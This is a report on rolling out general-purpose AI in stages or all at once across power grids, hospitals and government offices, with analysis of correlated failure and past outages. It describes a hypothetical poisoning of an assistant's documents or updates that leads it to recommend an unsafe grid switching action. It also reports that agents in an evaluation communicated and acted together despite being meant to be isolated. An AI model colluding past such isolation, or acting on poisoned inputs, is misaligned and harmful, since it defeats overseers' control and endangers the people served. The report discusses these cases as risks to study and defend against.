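# Staged and simultaneous rollout of general-purpose AI in power grids, hospitals and public administration

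## What is being rolled out, and the two ways to do it

Staged rollout and simultaneous rollout are two ways of bringing one AI system into many institutions. In a staged rollout, a few institutions start, and each further step depends on the results of the previous one. In a simultaneous rollout, all the institutions, or a whole population, start at once. Engineers have faced this choice with ordinary software for decades. It now arises with AI because governments and infrastructure operators are adopting general-purpose AI systems for whole organisations. Such a system can do many different tasks, so it can serve many institutions at once. It is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

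The main worry about starting everywhere at once is correlated failure, in which one defect can make many institutions fail together. Starting slowly raises a different concern, mainly that people who would have benefited go without in the meantime. Both problems are hard to address across power grids, hospitals and public administration, because a grid operator must catch an error within minutes, while the same kind of error in a tax file may go unnoticed for a year.

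### One system behind many tasks

AI in the broad sense is not new in these sectors. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That includes load forecasters, which predict tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather and past demand, and image classifiers that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. Rules engines, which calculate a benefit from income and household size by following rules that programmers wrote, are older still. Each of these narrow tools does one job, usually with its own supplier and its own tests, and an error in the load forecaster does not affect the image classifier.

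In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for operators whose computers control physical equipment. It sorts AI techniques by type. A statistical model fits a formula to data under stated assumptions. A machine learning model learns patterns that nobody programmed into it. A large language model takes a request in ordinary language and composes an answer, usually with some randomness that engineers deliberately add, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent also takes actions by itself.

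*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, distinguishes general systems from narrow ones by the general systems' ability to adapt to context, reason across mixed sources of information, use outside tools, and support work that runs partly without a person.

Gennai, the Japanese government's AI platform, has more than 40 applications, according to the Digital Agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), a presentation on its use within government. Officials use them to translate, transcribe recordings, search old parliamentary answers, research statutes, sort thousands of public comments and find out how the travel-expenses system works. In March 2026 the chat application offered three models from two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Applications that use the same model also share its defects.

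Thousands of different tasks can thus depend on one model version, one supplier and one update channel. Thapa and colleagues count update channels, cloud providers and document stores as parts of the AI supply chain, and warn that an attacker who compromises this chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault. The Japanese government wants to be able to switch to another model if a supplier breaks down or withdraws, and plans to work on this in fiscal 2027.

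For now, general-purpose AI in industrial plants is mostly used in the office. Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners say predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3, close to the physical process, and language models at levels 4 and 5. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because a model may invent a plausible falsehood. They also warn that AI systems may miss the strict timing that control equipment needs. The advice dates from December 2025, and models have improved since, which weakens the objection about falsehoods more than the one about timing.

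### Stages, gates and dates

A site is one unit that adopts the system, such as a control room, a hospital or a government office. A rollout can grow by adding sites, by adding tasks at the same sites, or by adding authority, meaning what the system may do by itself. A rollout is staged if there is a gate between each step and the next. A gate is a decision point with conditions written in advance for going on, waiting or going back.

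A schedule with several dates does not by itself meet that definition. Suppose a health service connects ten hospitals in March, fifty in June and the rest in September, and would do so whatever happened in March. The service has time to notice problems but has not committed to acting on them.

Real programmes often fall between staged and simultaneous rollout. Gennai went from about 1,200 Digital Agency staff in 2025 to a trial open to some 180,000 staff across all ministries in May 2026, with full use due in fiscal 2027. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *公共機関における状況*, a white-paper section on AI in public bodies, describes full use as depending on the trial's results, as it would in a properly staged rollout. But the prime minister had already set the May date for at least 100,000 officials in December 2025, and the Digital Agency's schedule doesn't specify any result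 that would stop the next step. Access also grew 150-fold in a single step, so most of the problems that the chat tools could cause at scale could first appear at that step.

A rollout is simultaneous if the sites start so close together that no site's results can inform another site's decision. Years of testing may come before a simultaneous rollout, but it has no gate after the start.

### What "switched on" can mean

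A minister who announces that an AI system is "switched on" for everyone may mean that all staff can open it, that all staff receive its advice, or that it can make decisions about all citizens. The system's authority can range from observing, to advising, to acting with a person's approval, to acting alone. An operator can limit the system to observing by running it in shadow mode, where it processes live data but nobody acts on its output.

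The largest example of access is military. According to the website of Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base in Texas, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told staff by email in December 2025 that a chat platform called GenAI.mil was live on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reported that the workforce numbered roughly three million and that the platform used Google's Gemini for Government. Measured by access, the rollout was almost completely simultaneous.

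Use still grew gradually. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users six months later. "Daily" is doubtful, since ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* counted just over 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform nine months after launch. Later in September 2026, a Pentagon official claimed more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. However these figures fit together, an employee who never opens the chat window cannot pass on the AI's mistakes, so giving everyone access can still expose an organisation gradually.

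Advice is a bigger step when it arrives as part of routine work, whether or not anyone asked for it. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical transmission operator, a company that runs high-voltage lines, whose AI assistant helps with incidents and maintenance planning. An attacker tampers with a document source or model update the assistant relies on. The assistant, which cannot switch anything itself, then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired employee who is short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. In practice, how much advising differs from acting depends on how much time and information the person has to disagree.

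The systems at the far end of the range take actions themselves. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries and the software plans the steps. If such a system can grant or refuse a claim, its errors affect citizens who never chose to use it.

AI use can also begin before the official start date. Staff may already use public chatbots for troubleshooting or code without approval, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. A site that a rollout plan lists as still waiting may therefore have been using AI for months.

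### First launches and later updates

A rollout can be the first launch of a new system or an update to one that people already rely on, though updates are easy to overlook as rollouts. Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform* reported in October 2026 that Gennai had gained an agent that carries out a series of tasks from a single instruction, such as preparing meeting minutes, summarising them and sharing them within a department. About 180,000 officials already had the platform. It is unclear whether they all received the agent on the same day, but the update gave the system more authority without a formal launch. Seo (2026), in *Japan to Introduce Autonomous AI in 500 Central Government Tasks This Year*, reported a much broader government plan to use autonomous AI for more than 500 tasks, including drafting budget requests and handling applications.

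A government can launch a system in stages and later change it for everyone at once. This happens by default when the supplier hosts the model, because replacing the old version moves every customer who depends on it at the same time. Institutions that run their own copy have more control over updates. Japanese ministries, for example, can use the Gennai service hosted by the Digital Agency or build their own from the agency's published code. A ministry with its own copy could update the platform at its own pace, though it might still call the same outside models.

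Some industrial devices now come with AI built in. CISA and its partners advise operators to specify in the contract when AI features may be turned on or off, and to keep that control themselves. Without such a term, the supplier may in effect choose the rollout date. A system's behaviour can also change without a model update if someone alters the documents it searches.

Some updates reduce dependence on a single vendor. GenAI.mil started with only Gemini, and about nine months later the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. It said that adding Grok would help it avoid relying on one vendor.

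### A control room, a hospital and a benefits office

Operators in a grid control room keep the supply of electricity equal to demand from second to second, and keep every line and transformer within its limits. They watch frequency, voltage and power flows, tell power stations to raise or lower output, and approve the disconnection of lines for repair. A wrong switching order can overload the remaining lines within seconds or minutes, and the problem can spread well beyond the control room's area. Automatic relays react first, cutting off equipment in fractions of a second. Operators then have minutes to respond, while consumers can do almost nothing. By contrast, a bad forecast for tomorrow leaves hours for correction, and a bad maintenance plan may leave weeks. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback, either older automation or manual control, and they warn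 that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills that manual control requires.

In a hospital, a doctor examines a patient and orders a drug or a scan, a pharmacist or radiologist does their part, a nurse gives the treatment, and all of them read and write the same record. A wrong dose can do harm within minutes, while a tumour missed on a scan may do harm over months. Any of the staff can catch a mistake, and sometimes the patient does, if they have independent grounds for doubt. If the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all read the same faulty summary, there are fewer real checks than there appear to be. A hospital in difficulty can also send ambulances to neighbouring hospitals, as long as they are not in the same difficulty.

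A benefits or tax office takes in claims and returns, compares them with records of earnings, residence and family, applies the rules, and pays out or demands money. A faulty batch run can produce thousands of wrong decisions in a night, but the first sign may be a missed rent payment weeks later or a demand for repayment the following year. A caseworker, internal reviewer or tribunal can correct a decision, but often only after the person affected has realised that something is wrong and complained. The money can usually be paid back afterwards, but it is harder to restore a home that someone has lost in the meantime.

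In some hazardous industries, an operator must present a safety case before running a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for an AI assistant that drafts discharge letters in one hospital does not by itself cover the same assistant in another hospital, or an assistant that orders drugs.

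### The position in late 2026

Most national plans officially call for a phased rollout. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* reports that the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents behind half of its government services within two years. Like Japan, it has promised a phased introduction, which will depend on performance assessments. Governments have introduced chat assistants less cautiously, as in the Pentagon's launch and Japan's 180,000-person trial. Officials in the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government write that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

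None of these programmes has given a general-purpose system power to act across grids, hospitals and public offices on the same day, and no other government appears to have announced such a step. These are national programmes, though, and a grid company or hospital group could give an assistant new powers at all its sites at once through an ordinary software update, without making national news.

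## Correlated failure: why many sites can fail together

When a hospital group updates its AI assistant at all its sites, any defect in the update reaches all of them. The harm depends on how often the assistant fails and on whether the failures happen together. Two sites fail independently if the failure of one gives no information about whether the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities. Correlated failure means that sites fail together more often than that product predicts.

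Suppose a hundred offices use an AI system, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. On average one office fails per month, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, ten or more offices fail together less than once in ten million months. If they are fully correlated, all hundred fail together in one month out of a hundred on average, and none fail in the other months.

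| In a given month | Independent | A tenth of each site's failures shared by all | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed sites | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no site fails | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all hundred fail | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the middle column, a tenth of each site's failures come from a cause that hits every site at once. This makes a mass failure more than ten thousand times as likely as it would be if sites failed independently, but hardly changes the average failure rate or the chance of a quiet month. An official who watches only the average would therefore miss the added risk. Failures do much more harm when they happen together, because working sites usually serve as the reserve for those that fail.

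### Three routes to a joint failure

The simplest way for several sites to fail together is through a common cause, meaning a single defect, input, update or supplier fault that affects them all. If a new model version confuses the day and the month in dates, every benefits office that uses it will misjudge the same kinds of claims. Separate networks and managers don't prevent this, because the offices don't need any contact with one another for it to happen. Ordinary software updates have caused large outages in this way.

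A cascade is a failure that spreads from one site or sector to another that depends on it, as when a hospital loses power because the grid has failed. Thapa and colleagues point out that sites and sectors can also depend on each other for information. In their hypothetical grid company, the assistant's bad advice may lead to protection settings that put more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools may then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment. A map of physical connections may not show this dependence on shared information.

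Sites can also fail together because they react the same way to the same signal. Suppose the assistants at a hundred hospitals all read a notice that a drug may run short, and each recommends ordering an extra month's supply. Each recommendation is sensible by itself and no assistant has malfunctioned, but together the orders empty the wholesaler's warehouse.

Human buyers might also all make the same choice, though there is some evidence that language models are worse at spreading out. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models playing coordination games kept choosing alike even when the game rewarded them for differing, whereas human players diverged. The paper itself studies a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings respond to what AI agents do. The agents' choices were extremely similar at first, and how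 long they stayed that way depended on the market's institutions. A rising price, for example, may therefore break up a common reaction, but only after the first rush.

Agents may also coordinate directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had communicated and acted together even though they were supposed to be isolated. Operators therefore can't assume that copies of an agent are independent just because the system was designed to keep them apart.

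The way sites come to fail together affects how much an early rollout stage can reveal. A trial at five hospitals can reveal that an assistant confuses dates, but not that extra orders from a hundred assistants will empty a warehouse, because five extra orders are too few to do that.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have long had this problem with backup equipment. A nuclear plant may install two pumps so that it can afford to lose one, but both pumps may have the same faulty seal. The beta-factor model splits the total failure probability of a unit, q, into two parts. A fraction β of the failures comes from a cause that disables every unit, and the rest affect one unit only:

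q = βq + (1 − β)q

Two redundant units both fail if the common cause strikes, which has probability βq, or if each happens to fail by itself, which has probability ((1 − β)q)². The chance of losing both is therefore about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each of two units fails with probability q = 0.001, and a common cause accounts for a tenth of those failures (β = 0.1), both units fail together with a probability of about 0.0001. The common cause contributes nearly all of this, and coincidence adds less than one in a million. If the units failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.001², or one in a million. The common cause therefore makes a double failure about a hundred times more likely.

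Adding a third unit hardly helps. If failures were independent, it would reduce the chance of all three failing together to one in a billion. With β = 0.1, the chance stays at about one in ten thousand because the common cause disables the third unit as well. Halving either β or q would halve the risk. To reduce joint failures, an operator should therefore seek a more reliable system, or less sharing between units, before buying more copies of the same system.

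The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that every common-cause failure disables every unit, as the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains in its handbook for analysing plant events. It cannot represent an event that disables two units out of five. Plant operators now mostly use finer models, but the NRC still considers this one useful when information on common causes is limited, as it is for AI assistants.

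The NRC's own models use alpha factors instead. The alpha factor α_k is the share of past failure events in a group of m units that disabled exactly k of them. Suppose two failure events in a hundred disabled all three pumps in a set, and each pump fails with probability 0.001. The probability that all three fail together is then about 0.00002, about 20,000 times what it would be if the pumps failed independently.

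Alpha factors suit a national rollout better in principle, since a defect may affect only the offices that use a certain feature. But estimating them requires a record of many failures across many sites, which the nuclear industry has and AI programmes have barely begun to build. There appears to be no measured β for AI assistants in hospitals or public offices. The closest evidence comes from experiments on programs and language models.

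### Programs that people wrote separately

N-version programming might lower β. Several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output is used. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

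Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all of them on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would give about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

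The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that the researchers checked first had appeared at both universities. One possible explanation they gave is that tests may more easily catch faults found in only one program and leave the shared ones, which matters for any rollout that relies on testing.

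Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. The programs in the experiment had at most 1,004 lines and solved a single problem, and Knight and Leveson had claimed only that using several versions may help less than theory predicts, not that it is useless.

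Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two programs each fail once in ten thousand cases, and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in a hundred million cases. A tester would need several hundred million cases to check this.

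Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, models from several companies and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if failures had been independent. Among the programs that failed at least once, 158 pairs came from different agent systems, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs used the circle through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

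Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

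### Language models from different companies

Most offices will ask a model questions directly rather than run programs it wrote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of the errors models make when answering questions. It covers 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

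Using different suppliers reduced shared errors surprisingly little. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy and, where known, other features such as architecture, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and about 7 points more often in the second. Those gaps are small compared with the agreement that nearly all pairs showed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator could buy both, believing that one would serve as a backup for the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate diversity, and that an auditor has to compare how the models behave.

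Shared errors also make it less reliable to check one model with another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and each grader overrated models less accurate than itself. When the grader and the graded model made the same mistake, the grader marked the answer as correct.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much using a mix of models improves reliability. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and let groups of solutions vote. Voting among five solutions from a mix of models raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24%.

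The low gain from five solutions by one model suggests that copies of the same model are not independent, despite the randomness in their answers. Nogueira and colleagues also tried three ways of wording the request, which made almost no difference.

They found that failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, than on ordinary inputs. The correlation scores were 3.39 and 2.04. Part of this gap arises because the score rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, but some gap probably remains.

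Whether better models will make the problem worse is less clear. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where two models were both wrong, and found that more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two programs failed the same test, and found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The few errors strong models still make may be mostly on questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which would increase agreement on wrong answers without making programs fail the same tests more often. Models newer than those in either study are now in use, and they may not follow either trend.

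Researchers also dispute what counts as too much agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that measured excess agreement can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. If some questions mislead every model, random guessing is a poor baseline, and part of the 60% comes from the questions. This is a good reason not to treat the figure as a fixed property of language models. It is less reassuring to someone running a hospital because, as Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs, failures on the same input matter in operation whatever their cause.

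Models that give different answers can still make the same omissions. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI recommended different brands but tended to leave out the same lesser-known ones. If the same holds for medical or legal work, two assistants that give different advice could still overlook the same rare disease or obscure entitlement. Evidence from shopping advice isn't enough to establish this, but it is a reason to test for omissions separately.

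### When everyone chooses the same system

Many sites can come to rely on the same model even without a national programme. Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this formally in 2021. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* summarises their result as showing that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off, even if it is better than any alternative each firm has, because its errors coincide. Each ministry could sensibly choose the best model on the market and unintentionally leave the government as a whole with a single point of failure.

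Bommasani and colleagues (2022) documented cases in which the same people got the same decision from systems that different organisations had deployed separately. Suppose the same people apply to ten agencies, and each agency refuses 10% of them. If all ten agencies share one system, one applicant in ten is refused by every agency, compared with about one in ten billion if the agencies decide independently. Applicants receive one refusal on average in both cases, so the agencies' own statistics look the same.

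Kim and colleagues simulated this with language models that ranked real CVs for up to twenty firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If twenty firms ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would invite the same quarter. But random ranking gives a very low baseline, because twenty competent human recruiters would also agree about many weak candidates.

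Some researchers think the worry is exaggerated. Peng and Garg (2024), as reported by Kim and colleagues, point out that firms still fill about the same number of jobs under monoculture, and that applicants who get offers have more to choose from. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and doubt that it raises the risk of people being shut out everywhere. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so this criticism comes from within the same line of research.

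Their argument concerns decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine, and it partly applies to public administration. Ten agencies that all apply the law correctly should reach the same decision, and a citizen doesn't benefit if they each make a different error. The argument applies less well to operations that depend on a reserve. A region needs some hospitals to keep working while others are down, however fairly each one treats its patients.

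*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier findings that, for many tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases. A government may therefore be able to use a mix of models without accepting a worse system, and could try to do so by using several suppliers. Evidence from language models suggests this would reduce the overlap in errors but not eliminate it.

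### What staging does to correlation

Staging limits how many sites are exposed while a defect is still unknown. But once the last site has joined, all of them run the same model with the same updates, so their failures are as correlated as if they had all started on the same day.

The benefit of staging therefore depends on when a defect appears. In a hypothetical rollout to 100 sites, five start immediately, 25 have the system after three months, and all 100 have it after six. A defect that appears in ordinary use within the first three months affects five sites instead of 100, provided someone notices it and the next stage is held back. Other defects lie dormant until an event triggers them, such as a change in the law or an unusual form. If that event is equally likely in any month of the first five years, the defect affects about 92 sites on average, which is only slightly fewer than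 the 100 affected after a simultaneous rollout.

Finding defects in the early stages makes the finished system safer, because the supplier can correct them for everyone. The total failure rate q falls, but the fraction β may rise if Knight and Leveson were right that testing removes unshared faults more readily than shared ones. The edge-case results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest a similar concern, since unusual inputs are the ones that a few sites are least likely to encounter in a few months. An operator could finish a staged rollout with fewer failures than before, but with a larger share of them affecting every site at once.

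With an update that reaches all hundred sites in one night, the operator also loses the protection that the early stages gave.

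## What happened when one software change reached everyone at once

On 19 July 2024, an update to a security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. That outage and the two described below involved ordinary software, so they are only indirect evidence about general-purpose AI. But a supplier can send a new AI model, or new instructions for an existing one, to all its customers in much the same way.

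### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes a program called Falcon that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not stage the release of the files that described new attack patterns for Falcon to look for, and one of these files caused the crash.

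CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the problem to a miscount. In February 2024 the company added a feature for spotting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. A pattern file could either set a condition for the 21st input or accept anything. As long as every file accepted anything, the program never tried to read the missing input. On 19 July a new file set a condition for it. The program then tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed both the program and Windows.

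The feature had passed manual tests, 12 automated test cases and a stress test, but the automated cases and the stress test allowed any value in the 21st field. Four pattern files that used the feature worked without trouble in March and April. A validation program checked the July file before release, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the file, much as Kim and colleagues' language-model graders approved mistakes they shared. CrowdStrike acknowledged that it had released the July file partly because the earlier ones had gone well.

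CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were those running macOS or Linux. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported Microsoft's estimate that the 8.5 million affected machines were under 1% of all Windows devices, yet hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the update. The usual number varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was practically complete by 29 July.

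CrowdStrike corrected the miscount and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. The company now tests every field and every new pattern file. It also releases these files in stages, starting with a small group and waiting between stages to look for crashes, false alarms and slow performance. Customers can choose where and when they receive the files. Because the July file crashed computers almost as soon as they loaded it, even a very small first group would probably have revealed the defect.

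### Disrupted services at US hospitals

At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Staff recorded their work on paper and later had to update the electronic records.

Tully and colleagues tried to measure the disruption nationally in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* by probing hospital networks over the internet for services that had stopped responding. They found disruptions at 759 hospitals, about a third of those they examined. The researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The other 632, more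 than half, were outside those groups.

The count could be too low because probing from outside finds only services reachable over the internet, so it would miss a crashed computer at a nurses' station. It could also be too high because a service can stop responding for other reasons, and Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage in the central United States at about the same time. This method also cannot show whether any patient was harmed. Still, it gives good reason to believe that hundreds of hospitals had trouble on the same day.

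### A defect that a staged rollout missed

Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 was caused by code that Google had released in stages. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report for Ventrata's customers, whose checkouts and payments the outage had disrupted. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's usage limits. On 29 May Google had added a new check and rolled it out region by region. The check would crash on a blank field, but it ran only when someone introduced a certain kind of policy, and nobody did so during the rollout.

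Two weeks later someone added such a policy with blank fields. Google copies policies to all its regions within seconds because customers' usage limits apply worldwide. Service Control then crashed in every region, restarted, and crashed again.

CrowdStrike's miscount had also passed through a staged release, as part of the February version of Falcon, and almost five months went by before a file triggered it. In both cases the stages tested the code but not the data that later made it fail. More sites or a longer wait would have helped only if one of those sites had happened to receive such data. Google would have had a better chance of catching the defect if it had also sent out the policy region by region.

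Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The emergency switch they had built for the new check was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Smaller regions recovered quickly, but in one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

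The outage also made it harder for customers to find out what was happening. Google's public status page ran on the same infrastructure, so the company could not post its first notice for about an hour. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. GitLab's services, which programmers use to store and build software, were disrupted for two hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reported that the failure also spread to several services at Cloudflare, another large internet company. Cloudflare took responsibility for choosing to depend on Google.

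Google promised to copy such data gradually, with enough time to detect problems, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. It also said that new functions in critical programs would start switched off, so engineers could turn them on region by region. And it would redesign Service Control so that requests could still go through if one check failed to run. A hospital or benefits office would have to decide case by case whether to adopt that last change. Letting a request through may be sensible when the system can't check a usage limit, but not when it can't check for a dangerous drug interaction.

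A later Google failure shows how a backup can fail without any rollout. In October 2026 a cable fault cut the only power supply in use at a UK data centre while a second supply was disconnected for repairs. Google Cloud (2026) explains that the main and standby controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors. Both detected voltage on the disconnected line, treated it as usable power and never started the generators. The standby controller therefore gave no protection, as the beta-factor model would predict. When the batteries ran out, work moved to neighbouring data centres and overloaded some of them.

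### Settings that skipped the gates

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. It uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that lists which traits to check, and Cloudflare generates a new version every five minutes to keep up with attackers.

On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this file, and duplicate entries appeared in it (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it had room for 200. The faulty copy exceeded that limit, so the software crashed, and people trying to open many websites saw an error page.

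An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, about three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline, but engineers took about two more hours to become confident that the file was responsible. They were updating the database gradually, so at first only some copies of the file were bad. The network failed, recovered when a good copy arrived, and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and staff suspected an attack. The gradual update also made the cause harder to find. After a gradual change, engineers can usually compare the updated part of a system with the rest, but here each new file went to the whole network, leaving no unaffected part for comparison.

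At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had restored an older copy. Most traffic then flowed normally, but the last services did not recover until 17:06.

In *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published a month later, Cloudflare acknowledged that it had different standards for releasing software and configuration. New software went first to employees, then to customers on free plans, and then to growing shares of everyone else. If measurements at any stage looked wrong, the system automatically restored the previous version. Configuration, meaning the settings and data files that control how software behaves, went to the entire network within seconds without these checks. On 5 December, another configuration change stopped 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

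CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both kept a fast channel because attackers move quickly. In December, Cloudflare's staff were trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. If they had staged the change over several days, attackers could have exploited the weakness in the meantime. An AI supplier would face the same problem if someone found a way to make its model reveal patient records. Speed also helps with repairs, as Google's emergency switch showed. But Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needed to change settings almost instantly, which suggests that an operator could keep the fast channel for emergencies and release everything else in stages.

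Cloudflare therefore decided to put configuration changes through the same release checks as software. It also planned to make programs use safe defaults when they receive a bad file, and to remove dependencies that had slowed the repair. Its security systems had locked some staff out of the tools they needed, and many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down.

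Cloudflare had aimed to finish by the end of March 2026, and its *Code Orange* (2026) announced completion on 1 May. Snapstone, a new internal system, now applies the gates to configuration changes by default, according to a third-party summary, sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026).

The repair programme contributed to another outage on 20 February 2026. Cloudflare (2026) traces it to a change that automated the removal of customers' internet address ranges. Staff had done this by hand, and the change was meant to make it safer. Improvements to a rollout process can contain defects, so they need gates too.

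Much of what determines an AI assistant's behaviour would count as configuration in Cloudflare's sense, including its standing instructions, the documents it searches, its content filters and the list of tools it may use. A supplier could release new models very carefully and still change all of these in one night.

### When the model changed but nothing crashed

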